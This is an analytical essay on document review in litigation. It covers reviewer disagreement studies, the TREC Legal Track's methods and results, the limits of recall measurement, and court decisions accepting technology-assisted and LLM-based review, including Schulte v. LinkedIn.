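Grossman and Cormack (2012) argued in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* that most of the inconsistency is simply error. They began with a game in which eleven people prominent in e-discovery tried to pick out, without a ruler, which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. Height and width always differed by more than 5 percent, so every T had a right answer. The players still chose nine different sets, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent. Disagreement alone therefore does not prove that there is no right answer.

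Grossman and Cormack's main evidence came from the 2009 TREC Legal Track. Law students and contract lawyers had coded about 49,000 documents, and the participating research teams could appeal any decision to a senior lawyer. The teams appealed 2,976 decisions and won 89 percent of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the documents whose coding was overturned and sorted them into clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive and arguable. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90 percent and clearly wrong on about 5 percent. They found only about 5 percent arguable, though they had expected most to be.

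One request, for example, covered the destruction of documents. A first reviewer was clearly wrong to mark as responsive an email that used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively. But reviewers could reasonably disagree about a message on deleting redundant copies of a credit list.

This is good evidence that reviewers make many avoidable mistakes, but it probably understates how many documents are arguable. A team has more reason to appeal a blatant mistake than a close call, and the sample left out the appeals that failed. Grossman and Cormack also acknowledge that they were not independent, because she had been one of the senior lawyers and he had taken part in the exercise. When she blindly recoded ten of her own decisions that he had doubted or contradicted, she repeated five, reversed three and called two arguable.

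In the Verizon sample, the original lawyers marked 10 percent of the documents responsive, while the later teams marked 24 and 29 percent. The gap seems to come more from the groups reading the request differently than from carelessness, though fatigue and distraction may account for part of it.

### One archivist and 401,960 emails

Differences in how reviewers interpret a request should matter less if one person reviews every document. Cormack and Grossman tested this in a 2017 paper, *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, with Roger Christman, Virginia's senior state records archivist. As part of his job, Christman had reviewed 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration. He first decided which ones fell under a legal hold (an order to preserve evidence) relating to the Virginia Tech shooting. He then separated the rest into archival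 records and non-records, and decided which archival records to restrict.

More than two years later, Christman recoded a sample of 2,798 emails without seeing his earlier decisions. His second decision differed from his first on 901 of them. About two months after that, he coded those 901 a third time, again blind, and Cormack and Grossman treated his third decision as final. For the other emails, they used the decision he had made both times.

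| Decision | Overlap between first and second readings | Recall of first reading | Precision of first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the legal hold | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| Archival record | 60% | 89% | 84% |
| Restricted record | 64% | 98% | 75% |

Christman agreed with himself more than most pairs of reviewers agree with each other, but on two of the three decisions the overlap was below two-thirds. His recall and precision look excellent partly because he judged his own work. If he consistently misread a rule, he would make the same mistake in all three readings, and the table would not show it.

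After the third reading, Christman remarked that it had been "a challenging review." Cormack and Grossman took this as a sign that many of the disagreements came from emails that were hard to classify rather than from random slips. That fits poorly with their 2012 conclusion. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), they called the idea that every document either is or is not relevant a "convenient fiction." The evidence suggests that hard-to-classify documents and random slips are both common causes of disagreement, and that their shares vary with the request.

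The study also simulated what would have happened if Christman had used continuous active learning and taken a second look at emails on which he and the software disagreed. Average recall would have been 93 percent instead of 95, a difference that was not statistically significant, and precision would have risen from 83 to 88 percent. He would have read fewer than half as many emails, with most of the reduction coming from the legal hold and restricted records. For archival records, which made up a large share of the collection, he would still have had to read 87 percent of the emails.

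### The ceiling on measured recall

Disagreement between reviewers limits the score that even an excellent review can get. Suppose two experts read the same collection and each marks 100 documents as relevant, 65 of which are the same. Together they have marked 135 different documents, so their overlap is 65 out of 135, or 48 percent, near the top of the range that Voorhees found. If the second expert's decisions are the answer key, the first expert found 65 of the 100 documents in the key, a recall of 65 percent, and 65 of the 100 documents the first expert marked are in the key, a precision of 65 percent.

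Voorhees described 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision as a practical upper bound for search systems, because people agree with one another no better than that. Grossman and Cormack call it a good result, about what to expect if one expert read an entire collection and was scored against a second expert's independent judgments. The Verizon reviewers fell well short of that level, with Team A reaching 40 percent recall and 48 percent precision when scored against Team B's decisions.

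The ceiling applies to the measured score, and the experts may be more accurate than it suggests. Suppose 100 documents in a large collection are truly responsive, and each expert finds 80 of them and wrongly adds 20 others. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 64 of the responsive documents and almost none of the wrong ones. Each will then score about 64 percent on both recall and precision when measured against the other, though their true score on both is 80 percent. Real mistakes are not fully independent, because some documents are hard for everyone, so an expert's true accuracy can't be calculated from the overlap.

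The limit also applies to recall and precision together. Any review can raise its recall by marking more documents responsive. The LLM tool in the Redgrave comparison could reach 88 percent recall this way, but its precision was 29 percent.

Combining judgments can make review more accurate. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a majority vote of three experts might reach about 75 percent recall and 75 percent precision, because a vote cancels some individual mistakes. Software can also supply one of the judgments. In a second simulation in their 2017 paper, Cormack and Grossman used the documents and assessors from Voorhees's study. An assessor reading everything would have averaged 57 percent recall and 69 percent precision. If the assessor had used active learning, and a second assessor had settled disagreements between the first and the software, the averages would have been 64 and 82 percent,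 with people reading about 4 percent of the collection.

Scores far above these levels may only show that a system has learned one assessor's preferences. On the collection that Parry and colleagues re-examined, the best ranking software scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the practical human limit, which they put at about 0.81. They warn that a higher score might reflect overfitting to the official judgments rather than better searching.

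In a lawsuit, a report of 90 percent recall and 90 percent precision is therefore a reason to ask who coded the validation sample. The coder may also have trained the software, or may have known how each document was classified in the review. Either would raise the score even if no more relevant documents had been found.

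## How the TREC Legal Track tested review methods

A fair comparison of review methods runs them on the same files and the same requests and has an outsider judge the results. The TREC Legal Track, a public exercise that NIST hosted between 2006 and 2011, tried to do this. Jason Baron, a lawyer at the National Archives, came up with the idea after he ran a huge search of White House email and found little research on which search methods worked best in legal cases.

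Lawyers wrote complaints and document requests for fictional lawsuits, and teams searched real files for the documents requested. In one complaint, shareholders sued a tobacco company over its "We're Smokin'" advertising campaign. Until 2008, the teams searched 6,910,192 scanned documents that tobacco companies had released under a legal settlement. In 2009 the main task moved to email that federal regulators had obtained from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Six teams took part in 2006 and 17 in 2010, including software vendors, a law firm and universities.

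The organizers also scored keyword searches. Lawyers playing the two sides bargained over search terms, as they would in a real case. In *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, Oard, Hedin and colleagues report the results for a 2008 request about in-store cigarette marketing. The defendant's opening list found 3 percent of the responsive documents, the plaintiff's found 22 percent, and the compromise found 7 percent. Poor scans had garbled much of the text, which may explain some of the misses.

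### The interactive task, step by step

In 2008 the organizers redesigned one part of the track, the interactive task, to resemble a real production. It had seven steps:

1. The organizers appointed a senior lawyer as "topic authority" for each request. This lawyer played the part of the attorney answerable for the production and decided what counted as responsive.
2. Each team could consult the topic authority for up to ten hours, by phone, by email or by sending sample documents.
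3. Each team sorted the whole collection into responsive and non-responsive documents, using any mix of software and people.
4. The organizers grouped the documents by which teams had marked them responsive. Three teams make eight groups, from documents that all three marked to documents that none did. The organizers drew a random sample from each group, a technique known as stratified sampling, and took a smaller share of the enormous group that no team had marked.
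5. First-pass reviewers coded the sampled documents in batches of about 500, using guidelines based on what the topic authority had told the teams. Some were volunteers, mostly law students, and in 2009 professional review companies coded some of the samples.
6. Each team saw these decisions and could appeal those it thought wrong. The topic authority's ruling was final.
7. The organizers scaled up the results for each group to its full size and estimated every team's recall and precision.

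The request about in-store marketing shows how the scaling worked. No team had marked 5,708,286 of the documents, and the organizers sampled 1,625 of these, so each sampled document stood for about 3,500. After appeals, 60 of the 1,625 counted as responsive. That implies every team had missed the same responsive documents, about 210,000 of them, or more than a quarter of the estimated total. Because of the scaling, one wrong decision in this part of the sample changed the estimate by about 3,500 documents.

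### What appeals did to the scores

The first-pass reviewers had marked 111 of those 1,625 documents responsive. The appeals cut that number to 60, which lowered the estimated total by about 180,000 documents and raised every team's recall.

H5, a San Francisco search firm, gained the most from appeals. Afterward it had 62.4 percent recall and 81.0 percent precision. The published sample counts imply about 42 percent recall and 64 percent precision before appeals, so its F1 rose from about 51 to 70.5 percent. Oard and colleagues report a rise of 27.7 points, which is inconsistent with both their sample counts and their statement that no team's score rose by more than 38 percent of its starting value. The appeals did not change the ranking of the teams.

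Teams filed 966 appeals in 2008, all but 16 of them about this one request, and the topic authorities upheld 79 percent of the appeals. The topic authority knew which team had filed each appeal, and no one had the job of defending the first-pass decision.

The appeals process also depended on how much effort each team put into it. In 2009, on a request about commodity deals known as prepay transactions, the University of Waterloo appealed 473 of its 497 disagreements with the first-pass reviewers and won 462. The University of Pittsburgh had 777 disagreements on the same request and appealed none. Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, found that teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements improved their scores more (a correlation of 0.86). They cautioned that a team that understood the topic authority well might do better in both its original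 review and its appeals. On one of the seven requests, teams appealed so little that the organizers told readers to draw no conclusions from the scores.

Appeals also revealed that one reviewer had apparently misunderstood the assignment. The reviewer had marked 64 percent of a batch responsive to the prepay request, while the other batches averaged 9 percent. Some of the marked documents were about football, the subject of a different request. The organizers threw out the whole batch.

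### Results in 2008 and 2009

In 2008, H5 read only 7,992 documents but submitted 608,807 as responsive. It wrote many narrow queries, each matching a few documents that were nearly all relevant. The other three teams on the same request had precision of 71 to 80 percent but recall of only 16, 6 and 3 percent.

H5 had also spent 485 minutes with the topic authority, while one of its rivals had spent five. Across all the teams in 2008, those that spent more time with the topic authority tended to score higher. The link was weaker in 2009, and the organizers could not rule out chance.

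In 2009, eleven teams submitted 24 sets of results for seven requests. The Enron collection they searched contained 847,791 emails and attachments according to Hedin and colleagues, or 836,165 according to Grossman and Cormack. Six of the 24 results had an F1 of at least 70 percent. Waterloo produced four of them, H5 produced one, and a joint team from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb and the company Backstop produced one.

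The joint team's scores varied widely by request. Its F1 was 80 percent on football and gambling, 32 percent on prepay transactions and 18 percent on the destruction of documents. Even the best scores were uncertain. Waterloo's estimated recall on the prepay request was 78 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 100 percent.

ZL Technologies, a software company, tested the common practice of culling files by custodian before a search. It submitted two sets of results for a request about financial forecasts. Recall was 17.5 percent when it searched the whole collection and 2.9 percent when it first limited the search to selected employees' files.

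A separate task in 2009 tested software that learned from earlier relevance judgments, between about 500 and 6,500 for each request. The best system's F1 averaged 21 percent. The teams had no topic authority to consult, but they were also searching the badly scanned tobacco files, so the low score does not show how much consultation helped in the interactive task.

### Technology-assisted review against human reviewers

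Data from the 2009 exercise made it possible to compare software with people, although the exercise had not been designed for that. In their 2011 article, Grossman and Cormack scored the first-pass reviewers' original decisions on the sampled documents against the final answers after appeals, and estimated how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. They then compared these estimates with the scores for all five sets of results from Waterloo and H5.

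| Request | Team | Recall, team | Recall, reviewers | Precision, team | Precision, reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule, FAS 140 | Waterloo | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | H5 | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
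| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The reviewers on the first two requests were mainly law students. Professional review companies handled the other three.

The two teams' F1 averaged 80 percent, and the reviewers' averaged 36 percent. Most of that gap came from precision, where the teams led by 53 points. Their 17-point lead in recall was not statistically significant. On two of the five requests, the reviewers' measured recall was higher than the team's, though again not significantly.

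The teams read far less, an average of 15,521 documents per request, or about 1.9 percent of the collection. Waterloo spent 118 hours on its four requests. The team first searched for relevant documents by hand and used them to train software originally developed to filter spam. It then read the documents the software ranked highest, spending about three seconds on each. A person looked at every document Waterloo submitted.

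The reviewers' very low precision on some requests is partly due to how few documents were responsive. In the prepay request, each sampled message from the group that no team had marked stood for roughly 300 others. If the reviewers wrongly marked six of these as responsive, the estimate would include about 1,800 wrongly produced messages, more than the roughly 1,524 responsive messages in the whole collection. The calculation is legitimate, because people reading everything would also make mistakes of this kind, but a few decisions can greatly change the result.

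Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 responsive documents that the professional reviewers had missed for the requests about football and document destruction. They judged 65 percent of the misses plain errors, including an email whose author expected to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31 percent went against the topic authority's guidelines but were defensible on another reading of the request, and 4 percent were debatable.

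### How far the comparison goes

Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams, knowing that these two had the best results on the five requests. They said they wanted to show what technology-assisted review could do, not what it usually does. To allow for having chosen the best teams, they also multiplied the probability of a chance result by eleven, and the differences in precision and F1 remained highly significant.

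That correction addresses the objection that the two teams were lucky, but it does not show that they were typical. Other teams submitted twelve sets of results for the same five requests. Six of the twelve had a higher F1 than the human reviewers, but only one had higher recall. A requesting party worried about missing documents would have done better with the human reviewers than with almost any team other than Waterloo and H5.

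Many of the human reviewers were student volunteers who coded one or two batches each and had less at stake than a firm handling a client's case. Their results give no reason to blame them for the low average. The students' recall was 76 and 80 percent, while the professionals' was 25 and 37 percent on two of their three requests. The requests differed, so this does not show that students are better reviewers.

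Grossman and Cormack argued that their method had, if anything, favored the human reviewers. The reviewers received detailed guidelines. For the accounting request, these included names and transactions that the teams had to find for themselves. The sample also contained a higher share of responsive documents than the full collection, so the reviewers were less likely to miss them through boredom.

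The article prompted William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, to write *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*. Durusau (2011), in *How accurate can manual review be?*, reposted Webber's account of presenting the paper at a workshop in Beijing. Grossman and Cormack compared the best of eleven teams with an average across careful and careless reviewers. That average doesn't show how accurate manual review can be. Showing that software can beat the best human review would require comparing the best teams with the best reviewers.

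Researchers also disagree about the answer key. e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) contrasts Grossman and Cormack's view that inconsistent coding is mostly human error with work by Webber and two co-authors suggesting that relevance judgments are inherently fuzzy. If Webber and his co-authors are right, the answer key records one lawyer's reading of each request, and a high score partly reflects how well a team learned that reading. This matters less in a real production, where the lawyer in charge also has to settle on a reading, though the other side may not agree with that reading.

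The appeals could have biased the key in either direction. Only the teams could appeal, and they had no reason to challenge a decision that matched their own. Grossman and Cormack reply that any mistake nobody appealed counted as correct, which raised the reviewers' scores. They found a few such mistakes.

It also matters that Grossman and Cormack took part in the exercise they wrote about. Cormack's Waterloo team produced four of the five results, and Grossman was the topic authority for the fifth. She had also been the topic authority for H5's winning request in 2008.

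The comparison is good evidence that a skilled team using software can match the recall of a conventional first-pass review, with much higher precision, while reading a small fraction of the documents. It does not show that buying review software is enough to produce that result.

### Could teams tell how much they had found?

A party in a lawsuit has no topic authorities or appeals to reveal its recall afterward, so it has to estimate it. In 2010 the organizers tested how well teams could estimate their recall. They used a new version of the Enron collection, with 685,592 documents, and gave each team examples already coded as responsive or non-responsive. For eight requests, the teams had to state the probability that each document was responsive.

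Adding up these probabilities gives the number of responsive documents a team expects to find. A team that gives each of 1,000 documents a 30 percent chance of being responsive expects about 300 responsive documents among them. The team's estimate of its own recall is the number expected above a cutoff divided by the number expected in the whole collection. The organizers compared these estimates with recall measured from a sample in which three volunteers coded each document and the majority decided.

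The table gives averages over the eight requests for four of the 20 entries. The figures come from *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*, by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues.

| Team | Top 20,000 documents: measured recall | Team's estimate | Top 100,000 documents: measured recall | Team's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox | 49.8% | 51.7% | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Open Text | 43.9% | 68.8% | 60.9% | 97.3% |
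| Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb | 42.5% | 8.0% | 62.5% | 28.5% |
| Democritus University of Thrace | 29.9% | 86.5% | 61.8% | 88.1% |

Ranking documents well did not guarantee an accurate estimate of recall. At the 20,000-document cutoff, half of the 20 entries misestimated their recall by more than ten percentage points. Open Text would have told a court that its top 100,000 documents held nearly all the responsive material, when they held about three-fifths. Backstop and Cleary Gottlieb underestimated their recall and would have kept reading long after finding most of the responsive material. The Democritus team submitted three entries that each had a measured recall of 29.9 percent, but its estimates were 43.0, 69.5 and 86.5 percent.

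The measured figures were imprecise too. For one request, the organizers estimated 2,544 responsive documents, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 479 to 4,608. For another, one entry's measured recall was 100.6 percent, an impossible figure that must result from sampling error. Averaging over eight requests reduces some of this error, but a party in a lawsuit has only its own case to measure.

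The 2011 exercise used three requests and a collection of the same size. According to NIST's *Overview*, teams could ask a topic authority to rule on up to 1,000 documents per request. They could rely on those rulings alone or add their own manual review. NIST's *TREC 2011 Legal Track Results* lists software companies such as Recommind and Open Text and universities such as Melbourne and Waterloo among the participants.

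In conclusions quoted by eDiscovery Daily Blog, the organizers said that from 2008 to 2011 several teams had reached recall "about as high as might reasonably be measured using current evaluation methodologies," with far less reading than manual review. They also warned that the tools for estimating recall during a review still needed much improvement. By the end of the track, some teams could find most of the responsive documents, but teams generally could not reliably tell whether they had.

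### What a good score did not certify

In a 2008 opinion that Oard and colleagues quote, Judge Paul Grimm expected the TREC Legal Track to identify reliable methods, and wrote that using them would help a party argue that its search had been reasonable. Oard and colleagues left open whether the track's results so far met that expectation.

The organizers had more modest goals, which TREC's page for the track lists as assessing search techniques, building shared test collections and providing baseline results for later research. They did not approve products or vouch for document productions in real cases. Participants signed an agreement about how they would publicize their results, but the organizers did not otherwise control what anyone said about the track.

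Each score also reflected a team's work on one request, rather than the software alone. H5's result depended on the analysts who wrote its queries, and Waterloo's on the people who read what its software suggested. A customer who bought the same software would not get those people. The joint team's scores ranged from 18 to 80 percent on requests about the same company's email. One good result therefore predicts little about the next case, and a party that wants to know how well its own review did still has to measure it.

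### The Total Recall Track and what is left today

The Legal Track did not run in 2012 because the organizers could not prepare new requests and answers in time. In 2015 and 2016, TREC ran a loose successor, the Total Recall Track, which tested ways to find as close to every relevant document as possible. Teams did well if they found the relevant documents while asking for few irrelevant ones.

In the 2016 Total Recall Track, a server took the place of the human reviewer. Each team's system submitted documents one at a time, and the server returned the relevance decision that human assessors had recorded in advance. A secondary aim, according to *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017), was to let researchers test systems on sensitive files without seeing the files. Some entries ran with no human help, while others allowed people to search and read as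 much as they liked.

The 2016 test used 34 topics and Jeb Bush's email. The main score was recall after a system had requested as many documents as the collection had relevant ones. The organizers' automatic baseline, a form of continuous active learning, scored 71 percent. The two human-assisted entries scored 67 and 51 percent, and the difference between 71 and 67 was not statistically significant.

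Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, then checked whether the scoring had been fair. The team that scored 67 percent had read documents before submitting any, and the score did not count that reading. On one topic with 38 relevant documents, the team read 83 documents and submitted the 38 it judged relevant, of which 33 were. The baseline found 37 of the 38 relevant documents within 83 requests. When Grossman and colleagues gave the other entries a matching allowance on every topic, the baseline's average rose to 79 percent and the weaker human-assisted entry's to 61 percent.

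The result was closer when three other assessors judged a small sample by majority vote. The human-assisted team scored 67 percent and the baseline 63, again not a significant difference. Grossman and colleagues wrote that they were surprised, because they had expected the best human-assisted entries to win clearly. They were assessing a contest they had organized, in which their own baseline had come first.

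Both tracks ended before LLM review came into use. Redgrave's 2026 comparison used public files, but it tested one LLM product against one review team and was not open to rival entrants. The older materials are still useful for research. TREC offers the relevance judgments and scoring programs from 2010 and 2011 for download, and Cormack and Grossman used the 2009 requests for their 2014 comparison of training methods. However, these collections are seriously flawed as tests of a current product because the answers are public, so a vendor can adjust its software until it scores well on them. An LLM's training data may also already include the Enron emails.

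## What courts require before a machine's review is accepted

Between 2012 and 2016, American judges decided that a lawyer who let software choose what to read could still certify a reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g), and Irish and English judges approved the same kind of review under their own rules. They did so before anyone knew how well the review in each case would turn out. Since then, litigants have mostly argued about how much of the process and its results the other side may see.

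### Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe

In October 2011 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, published an article on TAR, which he called "computer-assisted coding." Magistrate judges handle discovery disputes and other pretrial matters. Peck knew of no reported case that had ruled on TAR. Many lawyers seemed to be waiting for such a ruling, and he issued one four months later.

The case was a sex discrimination suit against an advertising group. The defendant wanted to use an early form of TAR on more than three million documents, and the plaintiffs accepted the idea but disputed parts of the protocol. Peck approved it. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) lists his five reasons: the parties' agreement to use TAR, the number of documents, the need to keep costs in proportion, the openness of the proposed process, and TAR's superiority to keyword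 searching and to reading every document. He relied on published research for the last reason, including Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article.

The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs the documents in its seed set and how it had coded them. Peck urged lawyers in later cases at least to discuss doing the same, and warned that a court was unlikely to approve a process without quality control. He did not expect the software to find everything, since the rules "do not require perfection." He also did not say that TAR suited every case, or that this protocol would suit the next one. Because both sides had agreed to use TAR, he did not have to decide whether a party could use it when its opponent refused.

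### Global Aerospace v. Landow

That question came up within weeks, in a Virginia state court. Three hangars at the Dulles Jet Center had collapsed in a snowstorm in February 2010. The Landow companies, among the defendants, held about 250 gigabytes of files that they thought might contain more than two million documents. The other parties would not agree to predictive coding, the usual name for TAR at the time. Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order*, filed in April 2012, asked the court to allow it and compared three ways of making the initial selection of documents.

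| Method | Recall, as argued | Cost, as argued |
|---|---|---|
| People read every document | About 60% | 20,000 hours and $2 million |
| Keyword search | About 20% | Less than reading everything, but probably more than predictive coding |
| Predictive coding | 75% or more | About one-hundredth of the cost of reading everything |

The recall figures all came from earlier studies, not from Landow's own files. The 20 percent figure was Blair and Maron's result from 1985. The other two were based on averages from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, which compared human reviewers with only the two best TREC teams. The cost estimate assumed that a lawyer could train the software with 3,000 documents or fewer.

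Landow had some evidence of its own against keyword search. In a preliminary look at three employees' files, 85 percent of the documents containing "inspection" were irrelevant, as were 64 percent of those containing "Jet Center." These figures measure precision and don't show how many relevant documents a keyword search would have missed.

The stronger part of the motion was Landow's offer to check the result. Before the software classified the remaining documents, Landow would give its opponents the training documents, including most of the irrelevant ones. Afterward it would draw random samples from both the retrieved and rejected documents, let its opponents inspect them, and continue the process if estimated recall was below 75 percent. Landow pointed out that nobody had ever made a party sample the documents that its first-pass reviewers had rejected or that a keyword search had missed.

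Two weeks later the court allowed Landow to go ahead but left the other parties free to challenge the completeness of the production afterward. The 75 percent target covered only what the software retrieved for Landow's lawyers to read, so a responsive document that a lawyer then wrongly rejected would not have counted as a miss.

### Rio Tinto and Hyles

Other courts soon followed. The U.S. Tax Court, for example, rejected an objection that TAR was an "unproved technology." In 2015, when two mining companies brought Peck an agreed protocol in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit a producing party to use TAR if it wanted to. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line.

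Peck added in *Rio Tinto* that courts should not hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. If they did, parties might avoid it for fear of spending more on motions than the software would save. He noted that courts were split on whether a producing party has to reveal its training documents, but he did not decide the question because the two parties had agreed on it. He observed that a requesting party could check a review in other ways, by looking at an estimate of recall made at the end, gaps in the production, or samples of the documents classified as non-responsive.

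In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the two sides took the opposite of their usual positions on TAR. Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted the court to make it use TAR, and the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with her lawyers that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but he refused to impose it because the city only had to use a tool whose results would be reasonable and proportional, even if a better one existed. He left open whether refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable.

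He relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, a set of recommended practices for electronic discovery. Under that principle, the producing party is best placed to choose how to produce its own files, including the technology. The Sedona Conference found that courts mostly decline to force TAR on a party that objects, and generally defer to a producing party's reasonable choice of method. Courts stop deferring if the choice is unreasonable or leaves the production deficient.

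Together, *Rio Tinto* and *Hyles* protect weak methods as well as strong ones. Search terms can miss most of the responsive documents, as they did in one matter Cormack and Grossman measured in 2014. If TAR only has to match keyword search, and courts rarely ask how well the keywords did, the comparison sets almost no minimum standard.

### Ireland and England

In *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* (2015), a bank asked the Irish High Court to let it use TAR on roughly 680,000 documents. Its opponents objected, but the judge agreed, on evidence that TAR was at least as accurate as manual review in large collections, and probably more accurate. He also wanted checks so that each stage of the process could be independently verified.

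The English High Court followed in 2016, approving the software in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, where both sides had agreed to use it on more than three million documents. The court saw no evidence that the software was less accurate than the alternatives, and manual review would have cost far more. The trial was also more than a year away, which left time to try another method if the software did badly. That last reason depends on someone finding out in time that the software has failed.

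English judges have been more guarded about newer AI tools. In December 2025, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in *Gormsen v. Meta*. It accepted such tools as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether LLMs would scale to a case that complex, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

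### A standard without a number

None of these rulings sets a recall figure that makes a review lawful. Courts ask whether the search was reasonable and proportional to the case, which is the language of Rule 26. The percentages in these disputes come from the parties. Landow proposed 75 percent. In 2025 a New Jersey judge accepted a drug-benefits company's commitment to aim for 70 percent or higher as "sufficiently reasonable at this stage." In July 2026 a California judge declined to raise Uber's target from 75 to 85 percent, but only because the production deadline was 11 days away, and he did not hold that 75 percent was enough.

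Courts have good reasons not to require a fixed recall score. The Verizon study showed that measured recall depends on who codes the sample and how broadly that person reads the request. Reviews with the same score can miss trivial duplicates in one case and the central emails in another. A fixed score would also leave out cost, which the rule requires judges to weigh.

Without a number, a judge can assess little except the description of a process. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) frame the question as whether the process around the tool is sound. But two teams in the TREC exercises could follow similar steps and get very different recall. Evidence of what a particular review achieved comes from sampling it, and the producing party holds the samples.

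### The case for leaving the producing party alone

It makes sense for a company and its lawyer to choose how the company's files are searched, because they bear the responsibility for the search. The company pays for it, and the lawyer signs the certification and risks sanctions if the inquiry was unreasonable. The company also knows which employees worked on a project, where they stored their files, and the in-house names they used, which outsiders would have little hope of guessing.

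Lawyers call a demand to examine how the other side searched for documents "discovery on discovery," and American judges tend to dislike it. The search is rarely relevant to who should win the case. Arguing about it can also grow into a separate dispute, with experts disagreeing over how a sample was drawn and what a wide confidence interval means. A requesting party with a weak case has some reason to want that dispute, because the expense may push the other side to settle. The rules also entitle the requesting party only to responsive documents, not to the rest of its opponent's email.

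When a party samples the documents it rejected, it creates a record of its own mistakes. Parties that run keyword searches and have people read the results often measure nothing, so they have no validation figures to hand over. If courts routinely ordered disclosure of sampling records, some lawyers would probably take fewer samples.

These arguments are strongest where the opponent wants to choose the method, inspect irrelevant files or reopen every coding decision, and weaker where it wants only a figure the producing party already has. The opponent's request was close to the latter in the first federal dispute over an LLM that made the final responsiveness decisions.

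### Schulte v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn's Premium subscribers sued the company in January 2022, alleging that it had monopolized the market for professional social networking and overcharged them. An interim order in the case set out an ESI protocol, an agreement on how the parties search, review and produce electronic documents. Under this protocol, each side had to disclose any plan to screen out non-responsive documents with TAR.

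LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings on May 15, 2026, and said it would use Relativity aiR, the LLM tool that Redgrave tested on the opioid files. On May 23 the plaintiffs asked for more information. LinkedIn answered that there was no seed or training set, that aiR was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each responsiveness category. The search strings left 204,444 documents for aiR to classify.

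The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, for three things:

- an order barring LinkedIn from using search strings to shrink the collection before aiR saw it;
- an order to run aiR on the complete files of all 19 custodians;
- figures on how the review was performing, including estimates of elusion, the document error rate and the number of people checking aiR's decisions.

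Beeler refused all three in an order signed on June 30, 2026, and entered the next day. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. She found that the plaintiffs had objected to culling in general and had not shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Earlier decisions, including *Biomet* in 2013, had allowed parties to cull by keyword before using TAR. Two custodians' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running aiR on everything would have meant several terabytes of data and the cost of processing, hosting and human review. But she ordered the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides could not agree.

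Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the performance figures. First, LinkedIn had already done what the protocol required, because aiR was "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and LinkedIn had disclosed its use. Second, a party that wants discovery on discovery has to show a specific deficiency in the production, not speculate about one. The plaintiffs had identified only the size of the population, 204,444 documents, and she held that a number alone was not enough.

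Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the *Schulte* order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness determinations. Peck, a former judge now at DLA Piper, sees it as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*, but he notes that the plaintiffs never challenged the use of aiR itself. Beeler therefore did not need to weigh evidence of the tool's accuracy, and Toal and colleagues point out that she did not say she was approving it. The judges in *Da Silva Moore* and *Landow* at least had before them published research and a plan for checking the work. *Schulte* is evidence that LLM review can go ahead without special permission, but not that a court has examined it and found it good enough. The order also binds no other court.

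Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends treating an LLM as TAR, arguing that it is another predictive engine in a familiar workflow. That argument is reasonable for sampling but works less well for disclosure. LinkedIn truthfully said it had no training set, but it gave the plaintiffs nothing to examine instead, such as the instructions given to the LLM.

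### The case for letting the other side see the results

Beeler's test requires the requesting party to show a deficiency before it sees the figures, which contain the most direct evidence of one. ComplexDiscovery observes that measuring elusion requires data that only the producing party holds. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* could not point to a responsive document that aiR had rejected, because they would never receive it.

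A requesting party can get around some of this by comparing the production with documents from other sources, looking for custodians with oddly few documents, or noticing replies to emails that are missing. The tenants in the Colorado housing case did this successfully, but a state agency and a consultant had copies of the missing emails. The method also finds only gaps that leave a trace. If a review misses four in ten responsive documents, scattered evenly through the files of 19 people, the production may still look ordinary. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study knew their case thoroughly and did not notice how much was missing.

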